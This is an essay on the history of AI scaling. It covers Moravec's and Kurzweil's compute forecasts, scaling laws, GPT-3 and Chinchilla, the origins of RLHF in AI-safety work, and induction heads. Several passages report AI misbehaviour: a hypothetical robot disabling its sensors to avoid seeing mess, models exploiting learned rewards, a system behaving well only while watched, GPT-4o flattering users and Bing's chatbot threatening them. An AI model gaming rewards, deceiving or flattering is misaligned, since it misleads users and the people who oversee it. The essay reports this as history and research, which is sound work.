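Forecasts of computing power had only a weak connection to the scaling of models. Moravec and Kurzweil had argued for decades that cheaper computing would bring human-level machines. But engineers with commercial aims measured how networks improve with scale before OpenAI did, and the people who led OpenAI's work learned to expect the improvement mainly from their own experiments. The expectation of AGI still mattered, because it gave OpenAI a reason to spend several million dollars in 2020 on training GPT-3, a much larger language model than anyone else was training. That spending probably brought such models forward by about two years.

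### Reading a date off the price of computing

The forecasters estimated how many operations the brain performs per second, extended the trend in the price of computing, and looked for the year in which an affordable machine would reach the estimate. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its job well. It detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs used about 100 instructions for one such detection, so a computer that matched the retina would need

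1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹

instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

AI programs in 1998 could use about 5 × 10⁸ instructions per second, which was too few by a factor of 200,000, or between 17 and 18 doublings. The gap would close in about 2016 if computing power doubled every year, as Moravec thought it was doing then, or in about 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months, as it had in the 1980s. Moravec's own estimate, for a machine costing about $1,000, was the 2020s.

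Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue had just beaten Garry Kasparov with about a thirtieth of the estimated power, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because Moravec had no separate evidence for the figure about Kasparov.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted connections instead. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. This gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. As Kurzweil pointed out, the disagreement matters less than it seems to, because computing power grows 200-fold in fewer than eight doublings. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his date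 of 2045 for the singularity also depended on a guess about how much machine computation it would take to transform society.

The dates depended much more on who would pay. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his own forecasts had changed:

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second for a brain | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | About a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
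| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, given the effort that went into weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

His predicted date moved about 45 years later, while his estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold. The higher estimate accounts for only about ten of those years, because he had found in 1974 that the cost of transistors was falling a hundredfold every decade. Most of the remaining delay came from his giving up hope that anyone would buy a huge computer for AI. In 1998 he asked why anybody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human when millions of real ones were available.

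Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Nvidia's best gaming card of 2022 cost about $1,600 and could do roughly 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations per second at ordinary precision. By the same measure, Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was too high by a factor of several hundred.

Neither calculation shows what program to run. John McCarthy, who had been Moravec's adviser, thought existing computers were already fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he estimated would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Kurzweil accepted that hardware was not enough. He hoped to copy the software from the brain, as Bostrom had hoped to in 1998, and expected that by 2030 tiny robots in the blood vessels could scan the brain from inside.

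Some of Moravec's and Kurzweil's remarks came closer to what happened. Moravec expected that, as programs grew, learning would set their many parameters better than overburdened programmers could. He imagined a factory using big computers to process large sets of training examples, then copying the result into many robots. Kurzweil thought that computers would learn to read in the 2010s and could then read all the world's literature. But neither man proposed making one network steadily larger and measuring how much it improved.

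### Legg's date

Legg is the clearest example of a deep learning researcher influenced by these forecasts. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that in about 2001 he had taken from Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* the claims that computing power and the amount of data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He reasoned that algorithms that could use both would become more valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them. Better algorithms would in turn make data and computing worth more and attract more investment. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI. His argument is better than a comparison of computers' speed with the brain's, because it gives a reason why people would write the software.

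In 2011 Legg gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that handled text, images, games and a robot arm, came fairly close to this in 2022.

In late 2025, Legg still gave a 50 per cent chance by 2028, but now for "minimal AGI", a system that can do the mental tasks most people typically do (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). He expected full AGI, which would also cover achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. He could keep the date more easily because "human-level" was vague enough in 2011 to allow this weaker reading.

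Gwern Branwen thinks about half of Legg's early confidence came from excitement about the neuroscience of the mid-2000s. Researchers have since dropped most of the designs that DeepMind based on that neuroscience. Legg didn't mention neuroscience when he explained his forecast in 2023, so his later account may be simpler than his original reasoning.

His forecast did not lead DeepMind to build the first very large language model either. Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes DeepMind as trying to reproduce the brain module by module, enlarging an algorithm only after finding the right one for each part. Someone who expects computing to keep getting cheaper can reasonably look for better algorithms in the meantime.

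Hinton and Bengio did far more than Legg to make neural networks work, and according to TIME, they dismissed his predicted dates until 2023. They did not need to share his forecast to work on deep learning.

### Who measured the gains from scale?

Other researchers came to scaling by measuring its effects. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained programs to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than", on up to a billion words of text. The programs kept improving with more text. Banko and Brill suggested that the field might do better to spend less on new algorithms and more on collecting text.

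Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, did the same for neural networks at Baidu. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on larger and larger fractions of a dataset, using about 50 years' worth of time on graphics processors. In each field the error followed a power law,

ε = α m^β,

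where m is the number of training examples, α depends on the task and β is negative. For translation, β was about −0.13, so ten times as much data cut the error by about a quarter. Theorists had predicted −0.5 or −1, which would have cut it by at least two-thirds. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper.

Hestness and colleagues justified this work by saying it could improve products. They wrote that new designs often depended on "unreliable epiphany", while larger datasets and computers were a lower-risk way to make progress. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), Jonathan Rosenfeld and his colleagues fitted a single formula that covered both network size and the amount of data. Researchers could use it to predict the result of a large experiment from small ones.

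Kaplan and colleagues published OpenAI's measurements four months after that, in January 2020. They had trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable values that include a network's connection strengths. With plenty of data and long enough training, the error followed

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying N by ten multiplies L by 10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84, a cut of about 16 per cent. An error of 3 on this scale means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 20. A model ten times larger would give it about 1 in 12. To halve the error through size alone, OpenAI would have needed a model about 9,000 times larger.

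Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 altered the error by only a few per cent. This made enlarging a network a safer way to improve it than looking for a cleverer arrangement of layers.

The theorists of universal intelligence responded to these measurements rather than inspiring them. Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, tried to explain the power laws in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) and credited Baidu and OpenAI with quantifying the idea that "bigger is better".

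### GPT-3 and the correction on data

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how best to use more computing power. Larger models learned more from each example, so the team recommended using most of any increase to make the model larger. With ten times the computing power, a researcher should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only about 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this rule with leading to large models such as GPT-3. But the scaling study overlapped with the work on GPT-3. Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, had helped with the scaling measurements, and OpenAI announced GPT-3 only four months after publishing them.

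GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2. Branwen estimated that training it cost about $5 million. The formula implied that the extra size would cut the error by about 30 per cent, but nobody knew what this would enable the model to do. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, without any change to its connection strengths. Even Branwen had expected the gains to start fading before this point. Many researchers were unimpressed, and *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper" as the consensus at the time.

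The estimates of the brain's computing power also left out learning. They covered what a brain does while it is working, but a network needs far more computation to learn than to give an answer. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take about a century on a computer with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second. Moravec had partly allowed for the difference. He thought the computers at the factory might be 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's, and at that speed training GPT-3 would take about five weeks.

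The advice to favour size over data was wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. With about the same computing power, it beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a model that is too large for its data undertrained, and treats scaling laws as local fits that may change outside the measured range.

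OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. At Chinchilla's ratio of twenty tokens per parameter, the same computing power could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. OpenAI was right that scale would help, but it could have got better results from a model less than a third as large.

### What persuaded the people who scaled?

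Dario Amodei, who guided the scaling measurements and helped lead the work on GPT-3, has said in interviews that he first noticed the effect at Baidu in about 2014, when speech recognition networks did better as he made them larger, gave them more data and trained them for longer. He wondered whether this was peculiar to speech until the first GPT suggested that it also held for language. Baidu's published results partly support his account. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Amodei's group in which a speech network of fixed size improved along a power law as the data grew.

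But Amodei had also been in contact with the early thinkers. Legg says he has known Amodei since about 2005 and has talked with him on and off about AGI safety. Amodei also took part in the 2013 conversation in which Yudkowsky explained MIRI's strategy. Most likely, the speech results persuaded Amodei that scaling worked, and his interest in AGI made him want to scale much further than speech recognition required.

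Ilya Sutskever had seen a large network succeed when he helped build AlexNet. Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that the ideas for deep learning were all there, but people lacked the data, the computing power and the "conviction" that combining them would work. His own conviction came at least partly from Hinton's laboratory, where people believed in neural networks for reasons unrelated to hardware forecasts. Moravec published his 1998 paper in the *Journal of Transhumanism*, a journal that few neural network researchers are likely to have read.

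Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for scale in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay published in March 2019. He pointed out that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, programs built on researchers' knowledge of the problem had lost to simpler programs that used much more computing power for search or learning. He attributed this to the falling price of computing, which was also Moravec's premise. But Sutton argued from past results, so his case did not depend on estimates of the brain's speed or of when AGI would arrive. The essay came out a month after GPT-2, so it cannot have started OpenAI's work on larger language models.

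### Did hardware set the pace anyway?

Moravec (1998) argues in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that computing power determines how soon intelligent machines arrive. If he was right, people's beliefs about AGI made little difference.

His best evidence was a comparison between chess and the rest of AI. From 1960 to 1990 general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold, but most AI researchers still used computers that ran about a million instructions per second, because they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Companies lent chess programmers their largest computers for publicity, and chess programs reached the world champion's level. The comparison is not entirely fair to the rest of AI, because chess suits programs that search through millions of positions, and the publicity attracted talented programmers as well as computers.

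Branwen makes a stronger argument in a draft, *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*. With the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive results on supercomputers years earlier. But finding those techniques required many failed attempts, and nobody would give them a supercomputer for that. They had to wait until computing was so cheap that failed attempts cost almost nothing. On small computers, programs with built-in human knowledge also beat general learning methods, which therefore look useless and lose their funding. Branwen concludes that inventing backpropagation or convolutional networks decades earlier would have sped up progress only a little.

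Estimates of what drove progress support part of this. In 2024 Anson Ho and his colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and that larger computing budgets had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had.

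In November 2025 Hans Gundlach and his colleagues tried to find the source of the algorithmic gains, which the earlier work put at a factor of 22,000 over the whole period. From small experiments and published results, they could explain a factor of less than 100. Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, whose advantage grows with computing power, so a researcher with a small computer would have seen little of it. Hardware therefore limited which designs researchers could recognise as good, but somebody still had to decide to try them at large scale.

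### How much sooner did large models come?

The computers for such a trial existed well before GPT-3. In 2017, the year Google published the Transformer, DeepMind used about half as much computing power for AlphaGo Zero as GPT-3 later took, by OpenAI's estimate. In Kaplan and colleagues' measurements, the error is inversely proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.05, so with half the computing power GPT-3's error would have been only about 3.5 per cent higher. Google could in principle have trained something close to GPT-3 in 2018. Doing so would have been harder than the totals suggest, because machines that train one large network have to exchange results constantly, while AlphaGo Zero used much of its computing power to play games, which separate machines can do independently.

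Branwen thinks Google lacked the belief in scaling. In his account, Google Brain wanted results it could soon use in products and DeepMind was looking for algorithms, while OpenAI could not afford to compete on those terms and bet its money on scale. He noted in October 2020, five months after GPT-3's announcement, that nobody else had released a comparable model larger than Microsoft's, which had 17 billion parameters. Some readers replied that models were already growing without OpenAI, and that no company would ignore for long that bigger models worked better.

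The models that other companies had already announced give a rough idea of the delay. Nvidia announced one with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, and Microsoft announced one about twice as large six months later. At that pace, another company would have reached 175 billion parameters towards the end of 2021. If the size had doubled only once a year, this would have taken until the middle of 2023. OpenAI's bet therefore brought models of this size forward by one and a half to three years. The figure could be higher, because Nvidia and Microsoft had seen GPT-2 and might have moved more slowly without it.

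The early AI-safety and singularity thinkers were responsible for only part of the scaling of models. Readers of Bostrom founded OpenAI and made AGI its goal, but Sutskever had worked at Google before he joined, and if he had stayed, he might have argued for larger networks there because of his own results.

The falling price of computing also makes a delay of much more than three years unlikely. If the price halves every two years, a training run that cost $5 million in 2020 would cost less than $2 million in 2023. A large company could spend that to improve its search engine or translation service, whether or not anyone there expected AGI.

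## Did worry about AI risk produce techniques that deep learning uses?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best candidate for a deep learning technique that came from fear of superhuman AI. Paul Christiano, who did the most to make it work with neural networks, came to the subject through LessWrong and MIRI. Most chat assistants have since been trained with some form of RLHF. But researchers who wanted an easier way to teach robots and other programs had already developed its main parts. Companies would also have needed something similar once they tried to sell language models, so worry about AI risk probably brought RLHF forward by only a year or two.

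### Christiano and the cleaning robot

Christiano was posting on LessWrong by about 2010, while he was a mathematics student. He later took part in MIRI's workshops. In 2013 he wrote a paper with Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on how a logical system could assign probabilities to statements about its own truth.

By 2015 Christiano favoured a much less formal approach. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he explains that the simplest plausible way to align a system is to have people judge its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train it to take actions they would rate highly, so nobody has to write down what people value. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people cannot always foresee consequences and a clever system might behave well only until it no longer had to, and he wanted to study those problems. But most machine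 learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had no interest in what might go wrong with it later.

Christiano's idea soon appeared in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper written for machine learning researchers. It uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to describe five ways a learning system could cause an accident. The robot might knock over a vase to take the quickest route, or disable its vision so that it sees no mess. It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or take habits it learned in an office onto a factory floor. The remaining problem, "scalable oversight", is closest to RLHF. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody has time to check everything it throws away.

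Amodei and colleagues suggested that the robot could learn to predict people's detailed judgments from a small number of them. They proposed a first experiment in which an agent learns Atari games while seeing its reward only occasionally. This part of the paper drew heavily on an informal essay by Christiano, one of the paper's six authors.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites Bostrom, but argues that researchers can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence. It lists Bostrom's institute and MIRI under "Futurist Community" and describes MIRI's work as more philosophical than its own. But its acknowledgements thank Legg and Herreshoff. Christiano's work was also supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded. The paper's authors knew the early thinkers' arguments well and had translated them into problems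 that a machine learning researcher could test. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls this list of problems a commonly cited taxonomy. RLHF is the clearest case of a technique that came out of the list.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported something close to the Atari experiment. Its six authors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and included Legg, Amodei and Jan Leike, who had written his doctoral thesis on universal intelligence under Marcus Hutter. The introduction cites Bostrom on the danger of giving a machine the wrong objective.

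Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward that a program can calculate, such as the score in a game. Nobody knows how to write a formula for scrambling an egg well, but people can recognise good scrambled eggs. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained one network to predict human judgments and used its predictions as the reward for training another.

The agent begins by acting more or less at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. The reward network gives every moment a number, and the numbers in a clip add up to its total reward. If the totals are r₁ and r₂, the network's predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

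exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

For rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 73 per cent. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same answer, because only the difference matters. If the person chooses the first clip, training widens the gap between the two rewards slightly; if the person chooses the second, training narrows it, with an adjustment about 2.7 times as large, because the network had given that choice a lower probability. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the 73 per cent to about 71.

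Meanwhile the agent practises, treating the predicted reward as a score. People compare clips of its new behaviour, which improves the reward network. The comparisons have to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected them only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the ball going back and forth endlessly.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks, although the agent never saw the true reward. Results were more mixed on the seven Atari games from DeepMind's 2013 paper, with 5,500 human comparisons per game. The agent beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the racing game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert.

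In the most striking result, a simulated one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons to do backflips and land upright. Making the comparisons took a person less than an hour. For the Atari games, the researchers estimated that a run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage. These results answered the complaint that human judgments were too expensive.

### From backflips to InstructGPT

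From the beginning, Christiano wanted to apply the method to language. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped him try it on an LSTM, but the results were not good enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and built a larger team, which got a version working with a Transformer in 2019. After further work on summarising text, the team began applying the method to OpenAI's commercial models.

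GPT-3 had learned to continue web pages rather than do what a customer asks, so a request for a story about a frog might produce more requests for stories. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to help correct this. The contractors first wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is efficient because nine ranked answers give 36 comparisons. A reward network learned from these rankings to score answers, and reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts trained the language model to get high scores. A penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from the version trained by imitation, since it could get high scores by exploiting the reward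 network's mistakes.

The contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, about 135 times as many. The reinforcement learning for the largest version took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. A little feedback did more to make the models useful to OpenAI's customers than scaling, which had made them better at predicting text.

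These figures include the effect of imitating the contractors' answers, which is not RLHF. InstructGPT won about 73 per cent of comparisons against a model trained only by imitation, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1 under the preference formula. RLHF was therefore a real improvement, but customers without it would still have had an assistant that usually interpreted requests correctly.

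Ouyang and colleagues, most of them on OpenAI's alignment team, described the work as part of a programme to align future AI systems, and cited Bostrom on problems that only superhuman systems would raise. But they found that InstructGPT usually followed instructions that could cause harm. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. Their method made the model more likely to follow instructions, which helps safety only if the person giving them means well.

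### Who else was close?

The reward formula comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and chess ratings use a similar idea. In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas published TAMER, a system that learns to predict a human trainer's feedback and uses those predictions to choose its actions. From 2011, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag in France developed reinforcement learning from people's rankings of a program's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm takes the same basic approach as Akrour's later papers.

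Christiano and colleagues claimed credit mainly for making the approach work with deep networks. Akrour's group had used small problems and described the relevant features by hand, while the 2017 agents learned from pixels or controlled robots with dozens of joints and other moving parts. Akrour's group also had people compare whole attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human effort.

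Others were taking the same step. In September 2017, three months after Christiano's paper, Stone and researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory published Deep TAMER, which learned to play an Atari bowling game from fifteen minutes of human feedback. Two years later, a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt trained a program to write summaries, using a reward learned from human ratings. The group's paper appeared in the same month as OpenAI's first paper applying the method to language models. Both groups could have read the 2017 paper, so their work doesn't show exactly when the method would have arrived without it. But Stone had already been working on the subject for eight years and did not need Christiano to suggest it.

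Commercial demand would have been a strong incentive by 2021. That year Google published FLAN, a language model it had trained by imitation to follow instructions for many standard tasks. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the same tasks, and their contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to this model's 78 per cent of the time. This was partly because customers mostly wanted writing and ideas, which the standard tasks seldom covered. In January 2022 Google described LaMDA, a chatbot that wrote several replies and chose which to show using a score learned from people's ratings. Training a model on such a score would have been a small further step.

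Without Christiano and his colleagues, somebody else would probably have combined deep networks with human preferences by 2018 or 2019, and a company would have applied this to a chat assistant by about 2023 or 2024. Much of the work between those two steps was tedious engineering with no obvious customer. The people who did it at OpenAI wanted to use the method in later safety research, so they had a reason to persist before it was profitable.

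### Did RLHF hasten the race?

A safety technique that makes AI more useful may also attract more money to AI and shorten the time available for safety research. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written a textbook on neural networks, quotes John von Neumann's general version of this worry. Von Neumann wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone "to separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen adds that a perfectly obedient system could still do enormous damage if its owner is malicious.

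In his 2023 essay, published two months after ChatGPT, Christiano argued that RLHF had been worth developing because researchers could not study its deeper failures until somebody had built it, and because more ambitious proposals for aligning AI used the same parts. He thought that imitation worked nearly as well commercially and that companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and language models at OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. He also thought that slowing AI by keeping it unhelpful could backfire, because people would underestimate it for longer and then catch up more abruptly.

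Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft that led to about $10 billion in extra investment. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved greatly since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT also succeeded because anyone could easily talk to it.

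Part of the disagreement about money was over what to count. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano found that plausible, and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought it was more like eight to sixteen weeks, because much of the extra money would go directly towards AGI and more companies would join the race. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so his figure for RLHF alone would be at least four to eight weeks.

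Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something just as good. Habryka answered that Schulman was himself motivated by safety. Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems*. Habryka also refused to count Anthropic as independent, because many of the same people had moved there from OpenAI. His objections are sound because the early thinkers had influenced these possible replacements too. Google's work on LaMDA and Stone's on TAMER are better evidence that others would have developed such techniques, because both began outside these circles.

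Habryka later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a test of how much RLHF mattered. In February 2023 the chatbot insulted and threatened some users, and Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had released it without RLHF. If he was right, imitation training was a poor substitute for RLHF. But Microsoft had also connected the chatbot to a search engine and released it in a hurry, so this one launch is not enough to establish how much RLHF mattered.

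Neither man could measure his number of weeks, and their ranges nearly meet. In his most damaging concession, Christiano thought the better argument against safety researchers was that they had helped to train large language models in the first place. That fits the history of GPT-3, which was much bigger than earlier models and whose development Amodei helped to lead. RLHF made such models easier to use.

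### What RLHF does now

By 2025 and 2026, RLHF was one of several training stages. In 2022 Anthropic began having a language model make many of the comparisons, following a written list of principles. In 2023 researchers at Stanford showed how to train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward network, using the same formula as Christiano and colleagues. Many companies and academic groups adopted this simpler method.

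Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from rewards that don't depend on human preferences. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, in January 2025, learned by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, so people didn't have to compare attempts. DeepSeek still used a reward network trained on preferences in a later stage, to make R1 more helpful and less harmful. Learned preferences remain useful for tone, open-ended writing and deciding when to refuse, where a program cannot check the answer. Companies publish too little about their newest models to show how much of the training each method accounts for.

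Models still have this weakness. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened its safeguards against flattery.

### Induction heads and the design of H3

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, is a second, smaller example. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, co-founded Anthropic and led much of its interpretability work. Anthropic hoped that understanding a network would let people tell whether it was safe. This was a response to the opacity that Yudkowsky had complained about in the 2000s.

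A Transformer contains many "heads", each of which applies attention in its own way. Catherine Olsson and her colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). For example, a text might contain "the cat sat on the mat" and later "the cat". An earlier head marks each word with information about the word before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head uses that mark to attend to "sat" and makes it a more likely next word.

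Olsson's team argued that such heads explain much of a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports strong support for this in small models made only of attention layers. Removing the heads from these models weakens the ability, and the heads and the ability appear suddenly at the same point in training. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

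Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this work to design a rival to the Transformer. Attention compares every word with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. A state space model avoids this by keeping a running summary x, which it updates with each new input u:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ.

The computation a state space model needs grows roughly in line with the length of the text, but such models were worse at language than transformers. Fu and colleagues, most of whom were at Stanford, used two small tests to investigate why. The first was based on induction heads, and a model had to recall what had followed a special symbol earlier in a sequence. The second tested associative recall. The model saw pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and then had to answer 2 when "a" came up again.

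Existing state space models were bad at recalling earlier items in a sequence and comparing items across it, so the team designed a layer, H3, that could do both. One part of the layer remembers the last few items, and another stores information over the whole sequence. When the model reads "2" right after "a", the first part still holds "a", and a multiplication lets the 2 into the long-term store. When "a" appears again, a second multiplication retrieves the 2.

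| Design | Induction test, % correct | Associative recall, % correct | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention (Transformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. H3 closed most of the gap with the Transformer. The tests did not reliably predict performance on real text, since S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on both tests but worse on real text. The team also found that putting two attention layers back was a simpler remedy. With those layers, H3 reached 19.6 and beat the Transformer, but Gated State Spaces reached 19.8 even though its design was not based on induction heads.

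This technical influence was real but modest. Fu and colleagues credit the Anthropic study as the reason they chose their tests. However, DeepMind researchers had tested networks on associative recall as early as 2014, so the Stanford team could have found the weakness without Anthropic, though the induction test exposed it more clearly. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes H3 as the first model to close most of the gap, but the design used in a model named Mamba replaced it within about a year. In Mamba, the current input controls what the summary keeps.

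### How much credit do the early thinkers deserve?

Christiano might well have stayed in theoretical computer science, where he had published on quantum money as a student, if nobody had persuaded him that AI was dangerous. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the people around them therefore deserve a good deal of credit for his choice of problem, and some for the choices of colleagues such as Amodei and Leike. Legg, also an early thinker about AI risk, contributed more directly by co-writing the 2017 paper, although we can't tell from the byline which ideas were his.

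They deserve much less credit for the method. RLHF is closer to Bill Hibbard's plan for machines that learn to pursue human happiness, which Yudkowsky attacked, than to anything Yudkowsky recommended. Yudkowsky feared a machine that would pursue smiles instead of happiness, and a model that flatters people to get their approval is a mild case of this. The 2017 paper cites neither man. The precursors it lists are largely the work of researchers like Akrour and Knox, who had worked on teaching machines through human feedback.

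If the early thinkers deserve credit for RLHF, they also deserve some of the blame for speeding up AI. Habryka recalled safety researchers telling him that nobody else was likely to do their work on RLHF, and that it would do little to make AI more profitable, since otherwise more people who wanted capable AI would already have been working on it. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF later, once it mattered commercially. In 2017 hardly anyone else with a large network wanted to train it on human judgments, so starting then gave safety researchers several years of experience with the method. By 2022 companies had their own reasons to use it. If this account is right, the early thinkers' recruits gained more time to study RLHF than they took away by making chatbots popular sooner, but only if they used those years to find out how it fails.

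## What do deep learning researchers say moved them?

Shane Legg went into AI after reading Kurzweil, and Paul Christiano came to it through LessWrong. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, say they instead wanted to know how brains learn or what intelligence is. Hinton and Bengio came to fear superhuman machines in 2023, but both say new language models led them to that fear.

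### Holograms, Piaget and a few simple principles

Hinton dates his interest to about 1964, when he was 16 or 17. A school friend told him about holograms, then a new invention, and suggested that the brain might similarly spread each memory over many cells. Hinton tells the story in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded after he won the Nobel Prize in 2024. He may not remember a conversation from sixty years earlier accurately, but he was already telling the story by 2014, and his career fits it. He took his first degree in experimental psychology. The 2004 proposal for the CIFAR programme he led was about how the brain learns. His University of Toronto web page, which lists an award he won in 2022, still gives his aim as finding an efficient learning procedure and showing that "this is how the brain learns to see".

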